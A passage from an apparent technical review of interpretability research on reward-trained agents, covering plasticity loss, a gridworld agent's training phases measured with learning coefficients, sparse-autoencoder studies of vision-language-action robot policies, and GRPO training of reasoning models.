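Leela's other advantages, which don't depend on whether its features have names, are easier to see in the research. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda suggested repeating some of the AlphaZero work on Leela, whose weights anyone can download. Because the network is a transformer, Jenner and colleagues could apply activation patching and study its attention heads as they would in a language model. They could also use weaker networks that Leela's developers had published to find difficult puzzles and informative ways to alter those puzzles. Cruz then reused their adapted version of the network and ran every experiment in two days on one consumer graphics card. Few reward-trained agents are this easy for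 a newcomer to start studying.

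## A gridworld agent followed through its training

Most of the work described so far explains networks after training. McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero through its training, but they could test every stage on an archive of human games. Most agents have no such archive. Their training data also change as they learn, which is one proposed reason why agents are hard to interpret.

### Why the training data shift

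Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has five steps to reach a lever five cells to the right, so it must step right every time. If it steps right with probability 0.5, it reaches the lever in $0.5^5$ of its attempts, or 3.1%. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it reaches the lever in 59%. The lever now appears in the training data about 19 times as often, although the corridor is the same. The cell just left of the start appears less often, because the agent's first step now leads there 10% of the time instead of 50%.

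Which actions count as good also changes during training, because, as Nanda points out in *200 COP in MI*, this depends on what the agent will do later. After a first step to the right, the agent still needs four more steps. It completes these 6% of the time early in training and 66% of the time later, so the same first step becomes about ten times as valuable. In language model pretraining, by contrast, the correct next word doesn't depend on how well the model predicts the word after it.

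Q-learning adds a third kind of shift, because the agent learns from its own estimates. When the mouse in the first corridor example stepped from cell 2 to cell 3, the update moved its estimate towards a target of 0.45. That was about half of what the target would eventually be, because the mouse had only half learned the value of cell 3.

### Effects on the network

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much overfitting to early data can harm an agent. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps. They call this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias. In a second experiment, they gave the data collected by a failing agent to a new network, which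 learned quickly, so the data were good enough but the old network could no longer learn from them. Periodically resetting an agent's last layer raised its typical score on 26 Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478.

Networks can also accumulate neurons that hardly respond to anything. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each neuron by its average activation relative to the rest of its layer:

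$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. If four neurons have average activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, those are also their scores, and the last neuron is dormant. In deep Q-networks that played Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. It rose even when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, but fell when the targets were fixed too. The main cause therefore seems to be the agent's changing estimates rather than the changing states it visits. Removing the dormant neurons did not affect performance.

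Loss of plasticity is a more general decline in a network's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of its network's neurons went dormant during the experiment. The environment was constant, so the changes in its training data came from the ant's own learning. The team found the same decline in image classifiers that had to learn a long series of new tasks, so it can happen without reward.

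Researchers still disagree about the causes of plasticity loss. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attention has moved from early overfitting to causes that are easier to measure, such as dead neurons and growing weights. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that weight growth can slow learning in some networks because doubling the size of the weights halves the effect of each update. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) argues that, for groups of agents trained together, a different measure of inactive neurons indicates plasticity loss better than dormancy does. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) says that most remedies leave open why the loss occurs. For example, a 2025 study found dormant neurons concentrated in the layer after the image encoder, but *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) notes that the study did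 not test why they stop working there.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly, as they do in most experiments. An agent's data may change either way, since its policy can improve slowly for a long time and then change within a few updates.

These are mainly problems for people who train agents. Dormant neurons may even help someone trying to explain a finished network, because they leave fewer active parts to study.

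### Vestigial organs

Shifting data might also leave obsolete circuits in a network. Nanda guessed that training with reward leaves many of these "vestigial organs", which were useful only early on. Suppose the corridor has a trap to the left of the start. An agent might first learn to detect the trap, then learn to go right every time, and keep the detector even though it never meets the trap again. If such leftovers are common, researchers will spend much of their time studying circuits that no longer matter.

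To test this, Nanda proposed training a second network to copy the finished agent's outputs. Because the copy learns only from the agent's final behaviour, it should not develop circuits that mattered only earlier in training. If it has the same working circuits as the original but is otherwise simpler, that would support the conjecture. The copy would also have to be trained on states the agent rarely visits, or it might lack circuits the agent still uses there.

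None of the studies discussed in this section ran that test. Sokar and colleagues mention a 2020 method that periodically resets an agent's network and trains the new one to copy the old, but they describe it as a way to improve learning. Their results suggest the copy should start from random weights, because a network with many dormant neurons was worse at learning to copy a good agent than a fresh network was.

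Dormant neurons are not clear examples of vestigial organs either, since Sokar and colleagues did not show that these neurons had ever done anything useful, though some might have. A trap detector would look dormant on the agent's current data because the trap never appears there, and removing it would seem harmless for the same reason.

### The mouse on an open grid

An agent whose training passes through recognisable stages offers a better opportunity to look for leftovers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. A few months later, in the study that supplied the first section's trajectory formula, Elliott and colleagues examined how the weights of such agents develop.

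The mouse and the cheese can be in any two different cells, which gives 14,520 possible starting positions. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and reaching the cheese on step $T$ earns a reward of $\gamma^{T-1}$, so shorter routes earn more. A mixing parameter, $\alpha$, controls where the cheese appears:

$$\Lambda_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{corner}} + \alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{uniform}}$$

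The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability $1-\alpha$ and in a random cell otherwise. The mouse starts in a random cell in every episode. If $\alpha$ is 0, always running to the corner is a perfect policy, and this situation led to goal misgeneralisation in mazes. The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.6, so at least 40% of the episodes have cheese in the corner.

The network has 197,444 parameters, less than a sixth as many as the Sokoban network. Elliott and colleagues divide it into six components.

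| Component | Role | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conv 1 | First convolutional block | 9,728 |
| Conv 2 | Second convolutional block | 41,632 |
| Conv 3 | Third convolutional block | 46,240 |
| FF 1 | First fully connected layer | 33,024 |
| FF 2 | Second fully connected layer | 65,792 |
| Policy | Scores for the four moves | 1,028 |

### Regret and complexity

The regret of a policy is the best possible average return minus the average return that the policy earns:

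$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$$

For example, if the cheese is five steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.98, a direct route earns $0.98^4$, or 0.92. A nine-step route earns 0.85, so its regret is about 0.07. Never reaching the cheese has a regret of 0.92. Because the grid has few positions, the team can calculate any policy's regret exactly.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a solution is by how precisely training has to set the weights. Take two imaginary networks with one weight each, where regret grows as $w^2$ in the first and $w^4$ in the second. To keep regret below 0.0001, the first needs its weight within 0.01 of zero, while the second can be off by up to 0.1. The second solution is simpler in this sense, with an LLC of 1/4 compared with 1/2 for the first. For a real network, the team makes many small random changes to the weights, favouring those with low regret, and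 measures how much regret rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\langle G(w)\rangle - G(w^*)\big)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, the angle brackets mean an average over the changed weights, and $n\beta$ is a constant that the team set to 1,000. Changing only one component's weights gives the complexity of that component.

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which describes how an idealised Bayesian learner trades accuracy against complexity. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reward. With $n$ observed trajectories, and $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

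$$n\,G(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose a crude policy has a regret of 0.3 and an LLC of 20, while a better one has a regret of 0.1 and an LLC of 100. After 1,000 trajectories the crude policy has the lower value (438 against 791), so the formula favors it. After 10,000 the better policy has the lower value (1,921 against 3,184). The theory therefore predicts that training will move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

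A susceptibility connects the weights to the data. It estimates how a component's complexity would change if one starting position became slightly more common in training. The team does not have to retrain the agent to find out. It makes small random changes to the component's weights and checks whether the changes that raise regret overall also raise it from that particular starting position. Leaving out some details of the sampling, the formula is

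$$\chi_C(s_0) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(G(w) - G(w^*),\; G_{s_0}(w) - G(w)\big)$$

where $C$ is the component and $G_{s_0}$ is the regret when every episode starts from position $s_0$. Elliott and colleagues read a positive value as a sign that more episodes from $s_0$ would make the component's part of the solution more complex, and a negative value as a sign that they would make it simpler. Each starting position gets six such numbers, one for each component.

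### Three phases

With $\alpha$ at 0.6, training typically passed through three phases. Regret stayed roughly level within each phase. Between phases, regret dropped sharply and the LLC jumped, as the theory predicts.

| Phase | Policy | Typical spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 0.00035 |
| 2 | A shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.0031 |
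| 3 | A shortest path to the cheese | 0.0119 at the start, 0.0022 at the end |

The policy in phase 1 ignores the picture, but it finds any cheese in the corner because moving up and left eventually leads there. The last two layers account for most of the network's complexity. In phase 2 the convolutional blocks account for most of it, which makes sense because the mouse now has to avoid walking past the cheese. This policy collects all the cheese in the corner and about 29% of the randomly placed cheese, or roughly 58% in all. The agent can gain the other 42% by reaching phase 3.

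In phase 1, the susceptibilities already separate positions where the blind policy can reach the cheese from positions where it cannot. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as latent geometric "understanding" of the grid. A less interesting explanation is that small changes to the weights hardly affect regret from positions where the mouse fails anyway. In that case, the susceptibilities would separate the two groups whatever the network represented.

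A few positions without reward also stood out in phase 1. In these, the cheese is just to the right of the corner and the mouse starts in the left column, or the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse starts in the top row. The team suspected that these positions help the agent discover phase 3. To test this, they trained new agents without them, and a control group without the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner.

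| Training | Agents | In phase 3 by checkpoint 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without mirror-image positions | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the suspected positions | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

The effect is large given that only about 20 of the 14,520 positions were missing. In these positions the blind policy takes the mouse to the corner, one step away from the cheese. A single stray move can then earn a reward that the policy would otherwise miss, which may be why these positions matter. Their importance was not visible in the agent's behaviour in phase 1, which is the best evidence that susceptibilities can reveal something about training that the policy does not.

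### Steering as an independent check

At the start of phase 3, the agent reaches the cheese equally well from every side, but the susceptibilities form two groups, one for the positions that phase 2 already handled (with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it or both) and one for the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network may handle the first group with a simpler procedure inherited from phase 2 and the second with a newer, more complex one.

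Agents trained with $\alpha = 1$ never had a bias towards the corner, but 79% of them also treated one or two of the four straight directions differently from the others early in phase 3. These directions varied between agents and depended mostly on the random initial weights.

To check that these differences affect behaviour, the team used steering. It recorded a layer's activations, $a$, then moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse and recorded the new activations, $a_M$. It then ran the network with

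$$a + s\,(a_M - a)$$

and increased $s$ until the agent stopped preferring a move towards the real cheese. If the network uses a more specialised procedure for some directions, those directions should take more steering. Across 79 agents they did, by an average of 0.076 in the second fully connected layer, and the difference had the expected sign in 76% of the agents. The first convolutional block showed a small effect the other way.

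The steering results and the susceptibilities agree, but not completely. In agents trained with $\alpha$ at 0.5, steering was harder when the mouse was to the right of the cheese or below it, even when the susceptibilities did not mark those positions as special. Steering therefore reveals some asymmetry that the susceptibilities do not.

### Simplification after the policy settles

In phase 3 the agent's policy hardly changes, but its weights continue to change. In ten agents followed closely, the LLC fell almost continuously, with a rank correlation of −0.99 with training time. The two groups of susceptibilities moved together, and their spread shrank to about a fifth of its earlier value. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training keeps simplifying how the network implements a nearly fixed policy.

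Some asymmetry remained. With $\alpha$ at 1, the team's criterion picked out special directions in 80 of 101 agents early in phase 3 but in only 2 of 97 at the end. Yet the directions it had picked out early were still harder to steer at the end, by an average of 0.127, up from 0.076. The team can't say whether the network merges two procedures, reorganises them or becomes less sensitive everywhere. The LLC might also fall if an agent only grew more confident in the same moves, because small changes to its weights would be less likely to alter a move.

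The simplification still matters for explaining an agent. Two checkpoints can behave almost identically while one is easier to understand, so it may help to keep training an agent well after its score stops improving.

### Looking for remains of phase 2

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, some agents go through phase 2 and others skip it. To test whether phase 2 leaves a trace, the team compared 79 agents that had gone through it with 25 that had not. At the end of training, the positions that phase 2 handles stood out more in the agents that had gone through it, as would be expected if the phase leaves a trace.

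But those agents had also reached phase 3 later, so they had less time to simplify. When the team compared all the agents 6,000 steps after they entered phase 3, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though a weak correlation with the length of phase 2 remained. In the steering results, the asymmetry that phase 2 was expected to leave behind was actually stronger in the agents that had skipped that phase (0.297) than in those that had gone through it (0.176).

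This is evidence against a lasting vestigial organ from phase 2, but only weak evidence against Nanda's conjecture in general. The agents were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The supposed leftover was also still useful, because the phase 2 policy is already optimal from those positions. A circuit that is no longer useful, like the trap detector, might last longer or disappear sooner.

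### How far the method reaches

The grid is a toy task, and its data shifts only mildly during training. Every episode starts from a random position, so even a policy that only moves up and left keeps encountering the whole grid. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent has to learn to reach the lever before it can learn much about the lever.

The theory also assumes that an optimal policy always earns the best possible return. That is true on this grid, where the result of each move is certain, but not for the mouse on the slippery floor, which may slip even when it chooses the best move. And the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, whereas the agents learned by policy gradients.

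The computation required is another obstacle. With the team's settings, measuring one checkpoint takes 35 sampling runs of 6,000 steps each, or 210,000 steps, while training the agent took about 65,000 updates. Sampling takes less computation for a language model in pretraining, because researchers can measure the loss by running the model once over existing text, whereas measuring regret generally means letting the agent act.

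Elliott and colleagues discuss applying the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. They did not try this, and expect it would need a substitute for regret that takes less compute.

### Explaining an agent and explaining its history

A finished agent's weights are fixed, so shifts in its training data should not make it harder to inspect. The Sokoban network supports this, since its training data shifted with its behaviour and Taufeeque and colleagues still explained much of how it plans. Shifting data is therefore a poor explanation for why finished agents are hard to interpret, unless they often retain parts that were useful earlier in training but no longer are.

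An agent's development is hard to study partly because its behaviour determines the data it sees. If researchers compare two checkpoints on each agent's own episodes, a neuron that detects the lever in the corridor will be active in 3% of attempts at first and 59% later because the agent sees the lever more often, even if the neuron's weights never change. Testing both checkpoints on the same states avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which experiences led to the change. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* compared CoinRun agents at five points in training and found that attention shifted more in agents that learn only from their current behaviour. The paper suggests that the close link between policy and data is responsible, but it could not test this because it used only one environment and fixed settings.

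After a language model is pretrained, researchers can search the corpus if the developer has made it available. If a feature seems to detect contract law, they can count the contracts in the training text. They can also ask how the model depends on each part of the corpus. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) estimated susceptibilities in a language model with 3 million parameters. These measure how each of the model's 16 attention heads would respond if the training text contained slightly more computer code, say, or legal text. The responses separated the heads involved in induction from the others.

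An agent's experience is often gone by the time researchers want to search it. One agent Nikishin and colleagues trained stored only its latest 100,000 steps, while the mouse on the grid trained for ten billion steps. Saving everything may be impractical, but if researchers save frequent checkpoints and the random seeds, as Nanda advises, they can regenerate any stretch of training in a simulator.

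Old episodes can also help to evaluate a new policy. In their theory, Elliott and colleagues store each episode with the policy that produced it and weight it by how much more likely the new policy is to produce the same episode. A successful trip to the lever under the early policy would have a weight of about 19 in an evaluation of the later one. These weights grow quickly with episode length. For 64 steps to the right, the weight would be about 20 quadrillion, so a few lucky episodes could determine the whole estimate.

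## Robot policies built on language models and the role of shared tools

Newcomers can start studying Leela's chess network quickly because others have already prepared it for analysis, as is normal in language-model research. If shared tools are the reason language-model interpretability is ahead, agents should be easier to explain when researchers can apply those tools to them. Robot policies built on language models are the best test of this because they act in the world but have a language model's architecture.

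### What researchers can download

Anyone can download an open language model's weights and much of what is needed to analyze them. The tool nnsight does a similar job to TransformerLens for networks written in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. Researchers also publish trained dictionaries, so others don't have to train their own sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which compares sparse-autoencoder steering with simpler methods, cites two of these collections, Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope, which has millions of features from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The website Neuronpedia lets people look up a feature and read the passages that activate it. Open-source tools for tracing circuits are also available, and Barez and colleagues provide code notebooks that reproduce key findings in the field.

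These tools don't cover every model. Each new model needs its own dictionary, because a dictionary trained on one model does not fit another. Outsiders also can't use any of the tools on a model whose weights are secret.

For reward-trained agents, most of the available material comes from single studies. The 2020 CoinRun team published its networks, Mini and colleagues analysed a maze network that another team had trained, and the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues is also public. These projects are finished, and nobody has much reason to update the networks. Leela's developers, however, have their own reasons to maintain it, because people use it to play chess. Trained dictionaries exist for the Sokoban network too, but they added little to what its channels already showed. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier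 and Maudet (2025) argue that activation patching, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery could all be applied to agents, including groups of agents, but they propose research rather than provide tools.

Decision transformers are a partial exception. A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes, each represented as a sequence of observations, actions and the return still to come. It learns to predict the next action, and users can specify a high return to get good play. Because it predicts the next item in a sequence, tools for language models work on it with few changes. In 2023 Joseph Bloom built a library on top of TransformerLens for studying small decision transformers in gridworlds. He later started SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders on language models. But even a complete account of a decision transformer would reveal little about learning from reward, because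 the network only learns to imitate recordings labelled with their returns.

### Robots that borrow a language model's words

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that starts as a model pretrained on text and images. Engineers then train it to copy demonstrations, usually recorded while a person controlled the robot. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and it outputs movements. OpenVLA, with seven billion parameters, outputs each movement as seven tokens, much as a language model generates text. The three-billion-parameter π0.5 uses a smaller network, called an action expert, to refine random noise into a short series of movements.

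*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* borrowed a method for naming neurons from language-model research. Each feed-forward layer in a transformer computes a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $w_i$ is a vector that is the same for every input. The vector has the same form as the activations that the model uses to choose its next token, so researchers can list the tokens whose scores it raises most. If $w_i$ adds 0.5 to the score of "slow" per unit of activation, an activation of 4 adds 2 to that score. In PaliGemma, the model underlying the robot policy π0, one neuron's list begins with "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

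The team took ten neurons from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0, and looked for a common theme in at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. Such themes were about as common after robot training as before. Four in 30 is a lenient standard, but the comparison suggests that many neurons keep their associations with words even though the robot policy only outputs movements.

The team then selected neurons whose tokens suggested "fast" or "slow", and fixed their activations at a chosen value while OpenVLA performed ten simulated tasks. The gripper moved on average 27.73% further when the team fixed the "fast" neurons than when it fixed the "slow" ones. The effect varied from slightly negative to large, depending on how many neurons the team fixed and at what value. Fixing "up" neurons had almost no effect in early layers and a much larger one in late layers.

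The team steered a version of π0 on a real robot arm in two tasks, with ten runs of each variant. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements. But steering the "high" and "fast" neurons gave about the same results as no steering, perhaps because the policy's ordinary movements were already high and fast. The speed test was also indirect, because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the team recorded what each steered version would have done next. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

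The demonstrations for these tasks varied in height and speed, but none were labeled as low or slow. The network seems to have connected the movements with words it learned in pretraining. This method is a poor test of software alone because it depends on the pretrained model's vocabulary, and it would have no words to list for a network that learned only from reward.

### Dictionaries that have to keep the robot working

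In 2025 the same team avoided sparse autoencoders because these need a lot of data and open robot datasets are small. Within a year other researchers were training sparse autoencoders on data from the policies' own runs. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained one on 500 runs, and Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 autoencoders across five robot policies.

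The usual quality check for sparse autoencoders, which measures how much of the variation in the activations they reproduce, did not carry over from language models to robot policies. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* also replaced a running policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and counted how often the robot still completed its task.

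| Policy and layer | Variation reproduced | Success without replacement | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA chooses each of its seven tokens from 256 values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. The next camera image then shows the result of the wrong movement, and the errors build up. Failed runs usually ended with the arm almost motionless, and the policy stayed stuck because the image no longer changed. Errors can build up similarly in a language model's text, but OpenVLA's errors feed back through the environment, another example of policy-environment entanglement.

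Grant and colleagues also found a problem with averaging activations, which a researcher might do to save effort. An autoencoder trained on the average over the 50 positions where π0.5 prepares its movements lowered the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, while still reproducing more than 95% of the variation. Averaging worked well for some other policies, so the right approach depends on the policy.

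Researchers also disagree about what the dictionaries contain. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues judged at most one feature in ten to be general, with the rest active only in a few episodes or scenes. It attributes this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged activations within each frame and had people name features by watching the episodes that activated them.

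Their alternative takes the names from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator reports whether each label is true. On a real robot, the labels come from joint sensors and from software that outlines objects in the camera images. A feature keeps its name only if the label is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, including in episodes not used to choose the name. Many features passed this test.

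The same rule assigned no names to individual feed-forward neurons in OpenVLA. This is compatible with the 2025 results because the two methods measure different things. A neuron's list of words describes what it adds to the output when it is active, not the situations in which it activates.

To test whether features caused the behavior they were named for, Ahmed and colleagues fixed individual features at a high value while OpenVLA ran. For 12 of 14 features named after movements, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, however, steering with a feature named for movement along one axis cut such movements from 36% of steps to 6%, even though the name reliably described when the feature was active.

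The named features could also be used to warn of failures. On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor using them detected 99% of failed attempts, slightly more than one using all the activations, with half as many false alarms. On the real robot, the main monitors were not clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. Explaining failures was harder than detecting them in simulation. With OpenVLA, a language model that wrote diagnoses from the record of active features identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

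### An object or a place

Robot policies have a version of the coin problem from CoinRun. If a can of soup is always in the same spot in the demonstrations, "go to the can" and "go to that spot" describe the same movements. Grant and colleagues point out that steering one feature can't separate the two, because the object and its place vary together in every feature.

Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them, step by step, while the policy was given images of a different scene and a different instruction. In 1,968 such runs with π0.5, the arm's movements resembled the recorded task in 99.6% of the steps that clearly matched one task or the other. In 50 trials on a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, and the arm went to the old position every time. They conclude that the policy stores movements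 tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why robot policies often fail when someone moves an object slightly.

The conclusion is stronger than this experiment supports. For π0.5, the team replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which left almost no computation before the network produced a movement. A policy that correctly located the can in its earlier layers would also repeat the recorded movement. Without the inserted activations, the real arm went to the displaced object.

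A test on SmolVLA, a smaller policy, is more informative because the team replaced activations in its two parts separately. Activations inserted into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while those inserted into the vision-language part mostly made it stall. In four of five policies, editing the vision-language activations also restored the right goal when there was no instruction. These results are consistent with the vision-language part selecting the goal and the expert working out the movement.

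Grant and colleagues also found that a policy can represent an instruction without obeying it. Linear probes identified the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy, yet π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 attempts when instructed not to.

### A robot policy tuned with reward

All of these policies learned by imitation, so their features show that language-model methods can work on a network that acts, but not that those methods would still work on one trained from reward. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. It examines π0.5 and two versions of another policy, GR00T, before and after further training with reinforcement learning in simulation.

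They found that much of the change was in the timestep modules, the parts of the action expert that keep track of how far it has got in turning noise into a movement. These modules adjust the activations $h$ in each layer, roughly as follows:

$$z = (1 + s_\tau)\odot \text{norm}(h) + b_\tau$$

The vectors $s_\tau$ and $b_\tau$ depend only on the refinement step $\tau$, not on the camera image or the instruction. If the expert refines a movement in three steps, each layer has just three versions of each vector.

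Oh and colleagues tested how much these modules mattered by building hybrids that kept the reinforcement-learning changes in only one part of the network. The table gives success rates.

| Policy and benchmark | Before RL | After RL | RL changes in timestep modules only | RL changes in attention and feed-forward layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
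| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

In π0.5, the timestep modules account for nearly all the improvement, though they make up only 28% of the action expert. But in GR00T N1.5, neither set of changes achieves much without the other, and in N1.6, either set is enough on its own.

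The changes to the timestep modules were also unusually simple. Between 6 and 30 directions captured 95% of the change to a weight matrix, compared with 250 to 650 after ordinary imitation training. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the choice of refinement steps used in training rather than to the reward. Reinforcement learning trains the network only at the few steps it uses when acting, whereas imitation normally covers the whole range. When they restricted imitation to the same few steps, the changes it produced were similarly simple.

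Probing and steering still worked on the tuned policies. To predict whether an attempt would succeed, the team measured how far the activations pointed along the change in $b_\tau$. On held-out tasks, this probe usually ranked successes above failures, both before and after reinforcement learning. When the tuned policy's activations strayed from their typical value in successful attempts, the team pushed them along one of these directions, which raised success rates by 2 to 4 percentage points on five benchmarks. Pushing them along random directions gave almost no improvement.

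This is encouraging, but the analysis differs from the work on imitation-trained policies. Oh and colleagues located the change but did not explain how it alters the arm's behavior, and they did not use sparse autoencoders or compare named features before and after. Reinforcement learning also started from a policy that could already do many of the tasks, whereas in CoinRun and Sokoban it had to build the network's representations from scratch.

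### Cause or result of the lag

The robot studies suggest that ready-made software matters less than the complaint about tools implies. The 2025 team changed OpenVLA's activations with a hook, a standard PyTorch feature that runs extra code in the middle of a network and works just as well on a small convolutional agent. For π0, which used a different library, they rewrote part of the network's code.

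Studying the same policy seems to help more. Ahmed and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Grant and colleagues all worked on π0.5, and *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) uses it to test linear probes as a monitor. Teams also reuse each other's methods. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) takes four measures of feature activity from an earlier robot study and uses them to compare different kinds of policy. Researchers who work in custom environments can seldom build on one another's work in this way.

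The order of events suggests that interest came before tools. The CoinRun networks have been public since 2020, and the game provides unlimited data and exact labels. Robot researchers started with little open data and slow, expensive tests, but Grant and colleagues list six other studies that intervened on robot policies, two from 2025 and four from 2026. They have also built Action Atlas, an open website for browsing their dictionaries, 79 named concepts and more than 10,000 videos. The field is still small, and *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls it "significantly underexplored", but researchers had a feature browser soon after people became interested in the field.

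Missing tools are therefore more likely a result of low demand than the original cause of the lag. They can still prolong it, because anyone who chooses an unstudied agent has to do the preparation that Cruz could skip with Leela. The extra work means that fewer people attempt such studies.

The growth of robot interpretability doesn't prove that demand alone would produce similar growth for reward-trained agents, because robot policies had more than demand. They also came with transformers, word representations from pretraining, and methods that needed only adapting. A better test would be to release a reward-trained agent with a maintained set of weights, dictionaries and labels, and see whether outside researchers start to use them. Leela is the closest existing example, though it lacks a public dictionary on the scale of Gemma Scope and learned from recorded searches rather than directly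 from reward.

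## What reinforcement learning changes inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models are a better test of how reward changes a network than the robot policies in the previous section, most of which learned from demonstrations. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, and developers train many of them with reinforcement learning. This training keeps the transformer architecture and the vocabulary. If learning from reward makes networks hard to interpret, a language model should become harder to interpret after this training, and the effect should depend on how much the training changes the model's internals.

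### Learning from marked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks the model's answers. Suppose a question asks for the price of 12 pens when three cost £2. The model writes eight solutions, and two of them reach the correct answer, £8. The program checks only each solution's final answer, not its working. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

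A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the eight answers with one another. Answer $j$ receives an advantage of

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_j$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the other six less likely.

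*IRDS* (2026) explains that the comparison provides no signal if the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of groups. Training therefore relies on problems the model already solves occasionally, which is one reason to suspect that it mostly strengthens existing abilities.

In this kind of task, the next state is always the current text plus the token the model chooses, so every transition probability in the first section's trajectory formula is 1. This nearly eliminates the policy-environment entanglement that caused so much trouble in CoinRun. The training data still shift, because the model learns from its own answers.

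### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, through 600 steps of GRPO. They pooled activations from 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, and trained a single sparse autoencoder on all of them, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. The numbering of features is arbitrary in each autoencoder, so if they had trained a separate one for each checkpoint, feature 500 at the start would have had no connection with feature 500 at the end. The main dictionary has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

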